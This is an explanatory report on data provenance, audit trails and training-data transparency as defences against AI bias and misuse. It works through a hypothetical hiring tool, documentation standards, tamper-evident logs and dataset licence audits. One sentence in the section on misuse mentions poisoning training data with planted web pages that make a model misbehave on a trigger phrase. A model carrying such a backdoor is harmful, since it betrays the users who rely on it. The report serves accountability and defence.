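# Data provenance, traceability and training-data transparency as tools against bias and misuse of AI

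## What it means to know who trained a system and on which data

Developers build most present-day AI systems by training a program, the model, on many examples and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit them. The choice of examples, and of what counts as a good output, therefore shapes how the finished system behaves. Data provenance is the documented origin and history of a dataset or model: who made it, from what, when, under what terms and with what changes. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset should come with a structured account of how it was made, partly to reduce unwanted bias and partly to prevent accidental misuse of data. Bias is unwanted when a system treats or serves groups of people differently in a systematic way that its users or the law would reject. Lawmakers have since taken up the idea of documenting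 data. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the European Union's AI Act and a Californian statute, AB 2013, oblige developers to publish some description of their training data.

In a hypothetical case, a supermarket chain uses a hiring tool that ranks applications for store jobs. The tool's vendor pays a large AI company to use its base model, a trained language model that others can train further to make new models, rather than training one from scratch. The vendor then fine-tuned this model (trained it further on a smaller, more specific dataset) on 200,000 old job applications from three earlier clients, each scored from one to five by contract workers. Few of these came from older applicants, so the vendor had a second AI model write several thousand fictional CVs for them. The supermarket's staff wrote a paragraph of instructions,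 set a cut-off score and switched the tool on. A 58-year-old woman applies, is rejected within the hour, and wants to know who trained the system that rejected her and on which data.

### Who trained it

Several parties had a part in training the system. The three former clients collected the applications, and the contract workers supplied the scores that defined a good applicant. The AI company trained the base model on text that other people wrote, and the vendor fine-tuned it. The supermarket trained nothing in the strict sense, but its instructions and cut-off determine which applicants hear back. European law distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, from deployers, who use it in their own work. Under this distinction, the vendor is a provider and the supermarket is a deployer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) instead uses "deployer" for the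 firm that adapts a trained model to a specific use, which here would be the vendor.

Commercial AI products can also involve several companies training on different data. Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which sell AI assistants to lawyers, each fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own legal data, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026). In a pending American lawsuit over hiring software, the vendor Workday argues that the three challenged features came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and that each customer configures the features for itself. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports this argument from the court filings; the court has made no finding on it.

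The AI industry as a whole has many parties. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 big model providers, searched the public web month by month from November 2022, and used a language model to extract every relationship it could find between organisations. More than 13,000 documents yielded about 9,700 organisations, or roughly 4,500 after excluding those that rarely appeared. One firm often fills several roles, and the links run in circles because user data flow back to improve the models upstream. The map is densest around the large providers and leaves out private deals, so it would miss a contract between a small hiring vendor and its labelling firm.

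The parties themselves often know little more. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents the chain as a graph in which each point is a dataset or a model and each arrow runs from an ingredient to what was made with it. A developer usually knows the direct ingredients of its product, sometimes the ingredients of those, and seldom the whole graph. If it can see *m* steps back, anything that happened between components further away than that is a hidden interaction. Suppose the model that wrote the imaginary CVs descends from the same base model as the hiring tool. The vendor believes it has added new information about older applicants, but it has fed the base model's own tendencies back into the tool. To notice this, the vendor would need to know the model lineage of both, meaning the sequence of base models, further training and merges that produced each one.

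Inspecting a finished model is not enough to determine how it was made. Hopkins and colleagues compare a trained model to a blended soup, and state formally that different combinations of data and training steps can produce a model with the same behaviour. Statistical methods can recover parts of a model's history afterwards, but someone has to record the rest as the model is being made.

### On which data

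The vendor might answer the applicant's question with "200,000 job applications", which would be true but would omit most of the data. Pre-training, the first and largest stage, trained the base model on more text than any person could read. Later stages used worked examples, rankings in which people mark the better of two answers, and then the vendor's scored applications. Developers often use human rankings to train a separate model that scores outputs, and then use those scores to guide the next round of training, so one set of opinions can pass through several artefacts before it reaches the product.

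User data are another layer of training data. If the supermarket's decisions go back to the vendor, next year's version will train partly on what this year's version recommended. Synthetic data, such as the imaginary CVs, are a further layer. Developers sometimes train one model on the outputs of another, which they call distillation. This can also happen unintentionally, as when a company uses a language model to write articles and the model's developer later collects them from the web as training text.

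A hiring experiment suggests how much the choice of base model can matter. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) told fourteen language models to act as a hiring manager and showed each one 24,024 pairs of applicants who were identical except for a name typical of Black or White Americans. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced the White-sounding name 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the thirteen later models had a significant gap in that direction, and nine had a significant gap in the other. The largest of these was 3.01 points, in Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B. The test detected no gap in OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. A vendor that replaces its base model may therefore reverse the direction of its tool's bias without changing its own data.

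Gao and colleagues suspect that the shift came more from changes in later training than from changes in pre-training data. This remains a hypothesis, since they saw only the models' answers. They also used a single model to represent all of 2023, and they tested general-purpose models rather than finished hiring products.

### Provenance, traceability, transparency and audit trails

Writers on this subject often use these four terms interchangeably. Provenance is the documented history of something. W3C's *PROV-DM*, a technical standard for recording provenance, describes it in terms of the entities, activities and people involved in producing a thing, with the purpose of judging whether that thing is of good quality, reliable or trustworthy.

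Traceability is the ability to follow links between data, model, deployed system and output, in either direction. Tracing backwards from the rejected application means finding which version of the tool scored it, which base model that version was built on and which applications were used for fine-tuning. Tracing forwards is necessary when, for example, a former client discovers it had no right to share its applications and wants to know which models and customers they have reached. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes a software-engineering standard that sensibly treats traceability as a "degree", since a vendor may be able to follow some links and not others. Full provenance for every dataset is of little use to the applicant if nobody recorded which dataset went into which version.

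An audit trail is a time-ordered record of actions. NIST, the American standards institute, specifies in its glossary that someone must be able to reconstruct the sequence of events from it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) adds that nobody should be able to alter entries unnoticed, and that the trail should record decisions as well as technical events, including who approved a release and who waived a check. Its hypothetical example is a bank whose mortgage assistant, a fine-tuned version of another firm's model, steers a customer to an unsuitable loan. Months later the bank needs to know which version was running that day, under which instructions and with whose approval, but that information is scattered across logs, configuration files and email threads. A datasheet for the training data or a model card (a short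 document on a model's intended use, training, performance and limits) would not have helped much, since both describe a single moment.

Training-data transparency means making the training data, or information about them, available to people outside the developer. A vendor can keep thorough provenance records and a complete audit trail without disclosing them, or publish a web page about its data that no records support.

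### How bias and misuse get in

"Biased data" is a common but not very useful diagnosis. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, illustrate this with two imaginary engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's because it had too little data on women. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague finds that his model rates women as less suitable for jobs and tries the same remedy. It doesn't help, because he had trained the model on human ratings of candidates instead of their actual qualifications, and more ratings from the same source had the same bias.

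The supermarket's tool could have both faults. Its sample includes few older applicants, so the model's scores for them are less reliable. Suresh and Guttag add that this can happen even when a sample matches the population exactly, because a group that makes up 5% of the population then makes up only 5% of the examples. The contract workers' scores could cause the colleague's problem, label bias, in which the model learns to predict a distorted stand-in for the quantity that matters. If the scoring sheet took a point off for gaps in employment, the tool will mark down people who stopped work to raise children or because they fell ill, no matter how many of them the vendor adds to the sample.

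Historical patterns are harder to deal with because they can bias a model even when the sample and measurements are sound. Suppose the former clients had accurately recorded who stayed in the job for two years, but older staff had left sooner because managers gave them the worst shifts. A model trained on those records would still reproduce the effects of that treatment. Whether to correct for this is a question of values that more data cannot settle. Suresh and Guttag's example is whether an image search for "CEO" in 2018 should have shown 5% women, when women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies.

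Design choices also introduce bias. A developer may fit one model to groups that need separate ones or test it on people unlike its eventual users, and customers may use it in ways nobody planned for. With language models, each firm in the supply chain can also add standing instructions that the others cannot see. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that when a model starts to treat some group worse, an organisation often cannot tell whether the cause is its own instructions, someone else's or the combination. Hopkins and colleagues found in experiments that a fairness requirement on a base model changed the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in the products that others fine-tuned from it, even when those products used a different definition of fairness.

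Provenance records help with only some of these problems. A count of applicants by age would reveal the thin sample, and the scoring sheet might reveal the bad label. But an accurate record of past unfairness looks like good data, and data documentation does not include cut-off scores or hidden instructions.

Misuse can involve data or models. Misuse of data means taking material without the right to it, holding material that is illegal to hold, or tampering with material, for instance by planting web pages that make a model misbehave when it is given a certain phrase. Misuse of models means hiding their origin or using them outside their stated purpose. A firm may conceal that it trained its model on a competitor's outputs, a practice that OpenAI's terms of use, for example, forbid. The supermarket might use its hiring tool to decide which existing staff to lay off. Licence and consent records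 can help show whether data was taken without right, and model lineage can help reveal a hidden origin. Only a log of how the supermarket uses the tool would reveal its use for layoffs.

### How much to disclose, and for which purpose

Calls for transparency seldom specify what outsiders should receive. Shen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of description and three kinds of access, and identify the minimum each goal requires.

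| Level | What outsiders receive | Goals for which this is the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Description of the data | Sources, size, processing steps; whether there is personal, copyrighted or synthetic material | Choosing a product that avoids personal data; assurance that the developer kept test questions out of training |
| 1b. Description of the supply chain | When, how and from whom the data came; consent, licences, vendors, labellers and their pay | Compliance with licences and terms of use; protection of data workers; with 1a, judging the quality of the data and the diversity of their sources |
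| 2a. Membership queries | A yes or no on whether a given document is in the data | Finding out whether one's own name, likeness or copyrighted work is in there; finding particular test questions |
| 2b. Samples | A portion of the data, or the prompts that generated them | Judging representativeness, if the sample is random and large enough |
| 2c. Full access | The entire dataset for one or more stages of development | Judging representativeness |

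The woman of 58 would need at least a sample (2b) that includes age to learn whether the vendor's data represent people like her. A published statement that the data come from "a diverse range of employers" would not be enough. She would also need a good account of the supply chain (1b) to learn how the contract workers arrived at their scores. The numbering is a little misleading here, because Shen and colleagues write that full access includes levels 1a, 2a and 2b, but they do not list 1b. She could have access to all 200,000 applications and their scores without seeing the scoring sheet, which the labelling firm could still be holding.

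Checking a disclosure often requires more access than the disclosure provides. Questioning a model cannot establish whether the people in its data consented or what the labellers earned. Even the developer's answer to a membership query, which asks whether an item was in the training data, has to be taken on trust until someone inspects the data. Membership inference differs in that an outsider tries to tell from the model's behaviour whether the item was there. An inspector has to establish whether the developer used the disclosed data and whether it used any other data. Shen and colleagues consider the second question very difficult to answer unless the inspector already knows what to look for. It is also unclear what counts as a document being "in" the data, since a search for exact wording misses paraphrases and translations.

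Their most important reservation concerns bias. They write that a representative dataset is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for an unbiased model. Developers can compensate for an unbalanced dataset by giving extra weight to scarce examples, and bias can still enter a model trained on balanced data through the routes described above. Someone therefore has to test the tool itself, not just examine its data, to find out whether it is fair to older applicants.

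### From a record to a changed system

Suppose the applicant is right, and the scoring sheet did cost older people points. For visibility to do any good, five things have to hold:

1. A true record exists. The labelling firm kept the sheet, and the vendor noted which scores went into which version of the tool.
2. The record reaches someone with a reason to look at it, such as a regulator, a journalist or the supermarket's lawyers.
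3. That person can interpret it and check it, which means understanding what a scoring rule does to a model and having some way to confirm that this was the sheet in use.
4. That person has the power to act, by ordering a correction, suing or taking their custom elsewhere.
5. The system changes, and the change removes the harm.

If each link held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time. In practice the links are not independent, since a court that can compel a vendor to produce documents supplies both the second link and the fourth. Ojewale and colleagues similarly define accountability as requiring identifiable actors, someone who can question them and possible consequences, with records supporting all three.

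At some point after late 2023, the Open Data Institute (ODI) examined 54 AI systems that had figured in reported incidents and found identifiable information about the models and data for only a minority. The institute calls transparency a prerequisite for informed decisions and for regulation, though no "silver bullet". "Prerequisite" seems too strong for merely detecting bias, since Gao and colleagues measured the gaps in fourteen models without seeing any training data. The word fits better for finding out where a gap came from and who could close it.

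People who learn how a model was trained often can't act on what they learn. A supermarket may dislike what it reads about a base model's data, only to find that every rival developer collected data in much the same way. Shen and colleagues observe that disclosure then doesn't help customers choose between developers. The vendor can also be unable to fix the problem. Hopkins and colleagues show that some upstream changes have effects that work downstream cannot undo, and the vendor can then only switch suppliers.

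Disclosure rules may also change a system for the worse. After the United States required food makers to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because declaring too much was less risky than declaring too little. Shen and colleagues expect that AI developers facing a disclosure requirement could likewise relabel or reprocess their datasets and keep using the sensitive material in them.

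## How provenance records and audit trails are made and kept

The applicant's case depends on records that several firms had to make long before she applied. If the labelling firm deleted its scoring sheet when the job ended, no court can order anyone to produce it. The table follows the vendor's 200,000 applications from collection to the supermarket's live system and lists the records each party could reasonably keep.

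| Step | Who keeps the record | What goes into it | Usual form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The three former clients | Jobs, places and dates; what applicants agreed to; the vendor's licence | Contract, datasheet |
| Scoring | The labelling firm | The scoring sheet; which worker gave which score | Written instructions, table of labels |
| Cleaning and additions | The vendor | Deleted applications; the model that wrote the fictional CVs, and its prompts | Scripts, machine-readable provenance |
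| Fine-tuning | The vendor | Versions of the base model and the data; settings; a fingerprint of the finished model | Training log, bill of materials |
| Release | The vendor | Test results by group; who approved the release | Model card, signature |
| Use | The supermarket | Model version, application, score, cut-off, any human override | Operational log |

The vendor has the fullest view, but it learns about collection and scoring second-hand and may never see the supermarket's log.

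### Documents for people

Gebru and colleagues borrowed the word "datasheet" from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. Their datasheet for data consists of questions in seven groups, which follow a dataset through its life:

- Motivation: who created the dataset, for what purpose, and who paid for it.
- Composition: what each item is, how many there are, what is missing, and which groups of people the data identify.
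- Collection process: how the items were obtained, what the collectors earned, and whether the people concerned knew and consented.
- Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling: what the creators changed, and whether they kept the raw data.
- Uses: what the dataset is suitable for, and what nobody should use it for.
- Distribution: who receives it, and under which licence.
- Maintenance: who corrects errors, and what happens to old versions.

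Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read the questions before collecting anything and answer them as the work proceeds, so that a question about consent, for example, can still change how they ask for it. They oppose automating the answers for the same reason. They spent about two years revising the questions, partly with product teams at two large American technology companies. Those teams were more likely to answer legal and ethical questions placed beside the relevant stage of the work than those in a separate section. After lawyers reviewed the draft, Gebru and colleagues replaced questions about regulatory compliance with factual ones that creators could answer without making a legal judgement.

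A datasheet written after the dataset was made usually has gaps. Gebru and colleagues filled one in for other researchers' 2004 dataset of film reviews and had to mark some answers as unknown, although they had chosen the dataset largely for its exemplary documentation. Even a datasheet that answers every question can omit important information. If the vendor writes that contract workers scored each application from one to five, it has answered the question about labels, but readers will not learn that the workers deducted a point for career gaps. The template that Microsoft hosts says that the questions are not a checklist and that Gebru and colleagues rely on creators to be forthcoming.

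Datasheets take time to write, and they suit datasets that seldom change better than ones that grow every day. Dataset creators may also lack the information they need to complete one. For example, the vendor can report how many older people are in its sample only if the applications include ages, which privacy rules may have kept out. Gebru and colleagues report that academic researchers have produced datasheets and that Microsoft, Google and IBM have piloted them.

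The equivalent for a finished model is the model card, a one- to two-page record that Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. It has nine sections: model details, intended use, relevant factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. It mainly reports how well the model works for different groups and combinations of groups. Mitchell and colleagues explain the need for combinations with a 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges saw no discrimination because the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men, which left no jobs for Black women. Similarly, a card that reported the hiring tool's results separately for women and for people over 50 could show acceptable results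 for both and miss a poor result for women over 50.

The model card format is weakest on training data. Mitchell and colleagues note that this section "may not be possible to provide in practice" and, in that case, ask only for a minimum, such as how the data are distributed over the relevant groups. A vendor can therefore follow the format and publish very little about its data. Model cards still seem to be far more common than datasheets. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 of them from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found that having a card had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model, though this doesn't show that anyone read the section on training data.

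### Records for machines

A person can read one datasheet, but not the documentation for thousands of datasets and models that feed into one another. PROV, the W3C standard for provenance, gives programs a vocabulary for recording and following these links. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains its three basic terms. An entity is a thing, such as a dataset or a chart. An activity is something that happened and used or produced entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for an activity. In the primer's example, a blogger called Betty suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart. She can use the chart's record to trace the steps that produced it, the government dataset behind it, and Derek, who compiled the chart for Chart Generators Inc.

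The vendor could describe part of its own work in the same way:

```
hiring-model-3         wasGeneratedBy     fine-tuning-run-12
fine-tuning-run-12     used               base-model-B
fine-tuning-run-12     used               scored-applications-2
scored-applications-2  wasGeneratedBy     scoring-job
scoring-job            used               scoring-sheet-1
scoring-job            wasAssociatedWith  worker-41
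worker-41              actedOnBehalfOf    labelling-firm
```

A program can trace the model that rejected the applicant back to the scoring sheet in four steps. It can also trace forward from a sheet later found to be faulty to every model that depends on it. This works only if each version of a dataset has its own name. PROV treats a revised dataset as a new entity, so a record that mentions only "the applications" would not show which scores the model learned from.

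PROV is an old and stable standard. Dublin Core, a metadata organisation, counts twelve documents in the family, all from April 2013, of which four are W3C Recommendations. PROV suits any field, from genomics to journalism, so it does not prescribe which facts an AI developer should record. A vendor could use it correctly and still leave out the scoring job altogether.

Croissant is a more specific format, made for describing machine-learning datasets. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) sets out version 1.1, published in January 2026. A Croissant description is a text file that accompanies the data. It gives the dataset's name, creator, licence and publication date, and describes the file layout in enough detail for training software to load the data. Version 1.1 recommends adding PROV statements, which can apply to the whole dataset, a single file, a column or an individual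 label. In one of the specification's examples, every label on an image links to the person who made it, with that person's gender and age. Similar records would let the hiring vendor check whether younger workers gave older applicants lower scores, but they would also be personal data about the workers.

Croissant does not require provenance fields, however. File fingerprints are also optional, although MLCommons strongly recommends them for versioned datasets. For a file that is still growing, such as this year's share prices, it recommends leaving the fingerprint out until the file is final. Even a completed field may be useless. The specification's opening example gives a 32-character SHA-256 fingerprint, which should have 64 characters. Perhaps the editors shortened it for display, but software that compared it with the real file would report an error.

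MLCommons (2026) counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata, which the repositories Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML all embed. ODI names Common Crawl, Encord and HumanSignal as new adopters. But the count doesn't show how many datasets include any provenance, and a repository can generate a basic description from existing documentation. A requirement at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, may do more to improve what the metadata contains. According to *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026), anyone submitting a dataset now has to include fields on its limitations, potential biases and intended use, and the organisers flag submissions without them during review.

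Croissant can also record conditions of use in machine-readable form, such as a rule that a medical dataset is for non-commercial research only. These conditions restrict a program only if its developers chose to make it check them, so MLCommons overstates their effect when it says they make the format an "active enforcer" of data governance.

Companies that buy and sell data have other priorities, such as rights and liability. IBM and 18 other enterprises wrote the Data Provenance Standards through the Data & Trust Alliance, a non-profit consortium. *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* (Bobbit) lists the eight areas they cover: source, lineage, legal rights, privacy and protection, recency, type of data, intended use, and restrictions. The standards organisation OASIS has taken over the work, and its *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026)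 opened a first committee draft, dated 7 May 2026, to public review until 12 June. OASIS reports that Hugging Face model cards have incorporated the alliance's metadata.

IBM, which helped write these standards, ran the best-documented trial of them. *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) describes how IBM's developers and researchers applied the standards to several kinds of dataset and its ethics teams checked the results. IBM reports that it cleared datasets for use faster, but it gives no figures and acknowledges that other changes to its technology and processes contributed, so it is unclear from the trial how much the standards helped. IBM's comments on the form are more useful. It suggested asking which privacy tool the creators had used instead of whether the data are anonymised, because legal definitions of anonymised data differ.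 Gebru and colleagues had made much the same change on their lawyers' advice.

### Bills of materials for AI

Software makers also use a bill of materials, which lists a program's components much as a food label lists ingredients. When someone finds a flaw in one component, any firm with such a list can check whether it is affected. The two main formats now cover AI models and datasets as well as ordinary code.

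SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, has an AI profile with fields for a model's type, domain, limitations and energy consumption. Version 3.0 is a draft international standard, which ISO's *Information technology — SPDX® Specification V3.0* lists as still in the enquiry phase. SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) announced a first release candidate of version 3.1 for testing in January and listed no final version by 12 October. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the candidate increases the number of relationships the format can express between components from 59 to 76.

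CycloneDX, a format from the software-security non-profit OWASP, has included a bill of materials for machine learning since version 1.5, according to Cloud Wars. Version 1.7 was due to become the second edition of an international standard, published as Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). The project announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December. By CycloneDX's own count, more than 300 tools support the format, but most of them are for ordinary software, so the number is a poor guide to how many AI developers list their training data.

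In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum elements to record. For each dataset, it suggests recording the origin, collection method, cleaning and labelling steps, licence, a fingerprint and, for synthetic data, the generation method. For each model, it suggests recording the lineage, including any model used for fine-tuning or distillation. If the hiring vendor followed this list, a reader might discover that the hiring tool and the model that generated the fictional CVs came from the same base model.

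The list has a different aim from a bias audit. Its examples of useful statistics include means and variances but not the share of each age group, and it has no element specifically for a customer's cut-off score. Whoever writes a bill may enter "unknown" for a model's fingerprint if they have no access to the model file, as is normal for a vendor that uses a base model through someone else's servers.

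Automation raises a similar problem. Pitloom, a tool that SPDX announced in October 2026, writes bills of materials by extracting metadata from model files and software packages. This saves work and avoids copying errors, but the tool can't report where the training data came from if the developer never recorded it.

### How to make a record hard to alter

After a complaint, the vendor has a reason to edit its records. Several techniques make such edits detectable, and each deals with a weakness of the one before.

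The basic tool is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. There are about 10 to the power of 77 possible values, and nobody has publicly shown two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. To check a file, the supermarket computes its hash and compares it with the recorded one. This check can't be relied on to detect changes if the vendor can alter both the file and the recorded hash.

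A digital signature ties the hash to a signer. The vendor keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature from the record's hash, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the hash. According to the G7 group, this gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. The reader still has to be confident that the public key belongs to the vendor and that nobody has stolen the private one. Cheating is easier for the vendor itself, which can write a new record in September, date it March, and sign it with the same key.

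An append-only log makes backdating harder because each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If a vendor alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 41. Correcting that copy changes entry 41 and breaks the link to entry 42, and so on to the end of the log. A vendor with the only copy of the log could still rebuild everything from entry 40 onwards, so somebody else, such as a customer or an auditor, has to hold a recent hash. If a customer receives the latest hash every month, the vendor cannot rewrite last spring's entries without producing a mismatch. Web browsers use public logs built on similar principles to catch wrongly issued website certificates. Such logs cannot reveal an event that the vendor never entered.

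### A worked example with eight files

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, lets a checker quickly verify one file against a long log or a huge dataset without needing all the other files. Each file is hashed, the hashes are then hashed together in pairs, and the pairing repeats until only one hash, called the root, remains.

Suppose the vendor keeps eight files. Files 1 to 3 are the clients' applications, 4 the workers' scores, 5 the scoring sheet, 6 the fictional CVs, 7 the cleaning script and 8 the datasheet. Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so this example uses three-digit ones. It combines two hashes with a toy rule, which is to multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results, and keep the last three digits. The first pair, 114 and 845, gives 342 + 5,915 = 6,257, which is cut to 257.

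| Level | Original files | After someone edits file 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Files 1 to 8 | 114, 845, 390, 271, 508, 633, 964, 027 | 114, 845, 390, 271, **219**, 633, 964, 027 |
| Pairs | 257, 067, 955, 081 | 257, 067, **088**, 081 |
| Groups of four | 240, 432 | 240, **831** |
| Root | 744 | **537** |

The vendor gives the root, 744, to an auditor on the day it trains the model. A year later, the vendor wants to prove that a scoring sheet was among the eight files. It hands over the sheet and three hashes: 633 for file 6, 081 for files 7 and 8 together, and 240 for files 1 to 4 together. The auditor hashes the sheet and gets 508. Combining 508 with 633 gives 955, 955 with 081 gives 432, and 240 with 432 gives 744. This matches the root, so the auditor can confirm that the sheet was among the files without seeing any of the applications.

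If the vendor deletes the line about career gaps before handing over the sheet, and the hash of the edited file is 219, the same calculation ends at 537 instead of 508. The auditor then knows that the sheet is not the original. With only a thousand possible hashes, the vendor could try different wordings until one gave 508, but SHA-256 has far too many possible hashes for this to be practical.

Each doubling of the number of files adds one hash to the proof, so eight files need three hashes and about a billion files need thirty. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof for a billion files takes up 960 bytes, whereas a full list of their hashes would take up about 32 gigabytes.

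The proof works only for exact copies. If cleaning removed the page numbers from a novelist's book, the hash of the novelist's own copy would not match the one in the tree. An ordinary Merkle proof also cannot establish that something is absent. The vendor can prove that the scoring sheet is one of the eight files, but cannot use the tree to show that there was never a ninth file outside it.

### Signed models and attested training runs

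Developers can sign models as well as records. A large model usually consists of several files of weights, the numbers that training adjusted. Signing software hashes each file and signs a list of the hashes. Before switching the tool on, the supermarket can then check that the files came from the vendor and that nobody swapped or damaged them on the way. Customers who use a model over the internet never receive the files, so they cannot check them and have to trust the version name that the provider reports.

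A valid signature proves who vouched for a record and that the record is unaltered, but not that it was true. If the vendor signs a list of training data that leaves out one dataset, the signature is still valid. The Merkle root has the same limit. It shows that the vendor had committed to those eight files by a certain day, but the vendor could have hashed a clean set of applications and trained the model on another. The hash of the data is unrelated to the hash of the finished model, so the only evidence that the model was trained on that data is the vendor's own statement.

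Hardware attestation is an attempt to replace the vendor's word with a statement from the computer chip that did the work. A training run would go roughly as follows:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the training program starts, the chip computes a hash of the program's code.
3. The program reads the data and computes their Merkle root, trains the model, and hashes the finished weights.
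4. The chip signs a statement containing all three: the code, the data and the weights.
5. An outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, reads the code to confirm that it trains on the data it hashes, and compares the other two hashes with the published ones.

If the scheme works, the vendor can no longer present one dataset and train on another. But its security depends on the chip, which the party under suspicion often has in its own building, and researchers have more than once extracted secret keys of this kind from commercial processors. A large training run also uses thousands of chips, and the scheme has to cover all of them and the connections between them. The vendor's statement would cover only its own fine-tuning, so the base model's developer would need to provide another. Proofs of training serve the same purpose without special hardware, by letting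 an outsider check intermediate steps of the run.

Even a flawless attestation is not evidence of the data's quality or legality. The chip would sign a run on stolen applications, or on scores that penalise career gaps, like any other run.

### Logs of the running system

The records described so far cover how the vendor made the tool, but finding out what happened to one applicant also requires a log of the tool in use. A useful entry would include the time, the exact version of the model, the standing instructions and cut-off score in force, the application as the model received it, and the score. The log also has to contain the original output, because language models often choose their words partly at random and running the same application again may give a different result.

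The log should also record human decisions. If a recruiter can overrule the tool, the entry should show what the tool recommended, what the recruiter decided, who the recruiter was and when they decided. Auditors can then check the common assurance that a person reviews every decision. If the recruiters accepted all 5,000 recommendations in a month, most of them within two seconds, the review was probably a formality.

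Storage costs the supermarket almost nothing. Half a million applications a year at 50 kilobytes each come to 25 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. A chatbot with a billion exchanges a day, at 4 kilobytes each, would add 4,000 gigabytes to its log every day, or almost 1.5 million gigabytes a year. Old models take up space too, since anyone who wants to test last year's version needs a copy of it. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes per weight, occupies 140 gigabytes.

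Privacy is the harder problem, because the supermarket's log contains CVs mostly from people who weren't hired, some of whom mentioned an illness to explain a career gap. Leaving out personal details makes the log safer but also less useful, because nobody can check for age bias without knowing the applicants' ages. One compromise is to store ages separately and give access only to the people who run that check.

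An append-only log also conflicts with the deletion of personal data, since removing an old entry breaks the chain. The CV is therefore usually kept in ordinary storage, with only its hash in the log, so that the supermarket can delete the CV without breaking the chain. A plain hash can still reveal short pieces of information such as a date of birth, because a century has only about 36,500 dates and a computer can quickly hash them all to find the match. To prevent this, the software should add a long random number to each item before hashing it, and delete that number together with the item.

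Someone must also decide how long to keep the entries. The law sets a minimum period for some systems, but keeping entries longer exposes more personal data to theft. If the supermarket deletes its entries after six months and the applicant complains in the seventh, nobody can establish which version of the tool rejected her or what score it gave, although the vendor's training records can still show how the tool was made.

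## Audits of widely used training datasets

When a dataset is poorly documented, outsiders can sometimes reconstruct its records from the data. Some audits trace a dataset's sources and licences, while others examine its text and images. Both kinds require access to the data, so they mostly cover datasets that anyone can download.

If the hiring vendor wanted its tool to explain rankings in fluent prose, it might well download such a dataset, a free collection of example questions and answers, from Hugging Face. A label on the download page should show whether commercial use is allowed.

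### Licences and sources of 1,858 text datasets

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of lawyers and machine-learning researchers, checked such labels by hand. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) covers 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data, containing a total of 1,858 datasets. Many of these collections, such as the Flan Collection with its 450 datasets, repackage older work, and the original terms can get lost in the process.

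For each dataset, the annotators gathered every licence statement they could find in the accompanying paper and on three websites that host or list datasets. They looked for a licence that the creators had applied to the data itself, since a licence on the same page often covers only the code. They sorted the licences by whether they allow commercial use, require credit, or oblige anyone who adapts the data to keep the same terms. If a dataset had several licences, the strictest one counted. Volunteers also read roughly 500 academic papers to find out where the text came from.

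| Website | Datasets with no licence listed | Same category of permitted use as the annotators found | Listed as open to commercial use, although the annotators found a restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 58 of 519 |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 122 of 462 |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 7 of 351 |

Manual tracing reduced the share of datasets with no known licence from about 70% to 31%. Mahari and colleagues also report error rates of more than 50%, a figure that is easy to misread because most of the mismatches in the table are missing labels. Hugging Face listed a licence for 569 of the datasets. The annotators agreed with the licence category in 260 cases, disagreed in 134, and found no licence that clearly covered the data in the other 175. So more than half of the labels were wrong or unsupported, but fewer than a quarter contradicted a licence the annotators had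 found. The errors that matter most to the vendor affect 122 datasets that looked free for commercial use but weren't. Contributors had often mistaken the code's licence for the data's.

The number of restricted datasets also depends on a disputed legal point. About 12% of the licences were OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid training competing models. Mahari and colleagues treated this clause as a ban on commercial use, although the terms may not bind someone who only downloads a dataset that another person generated.

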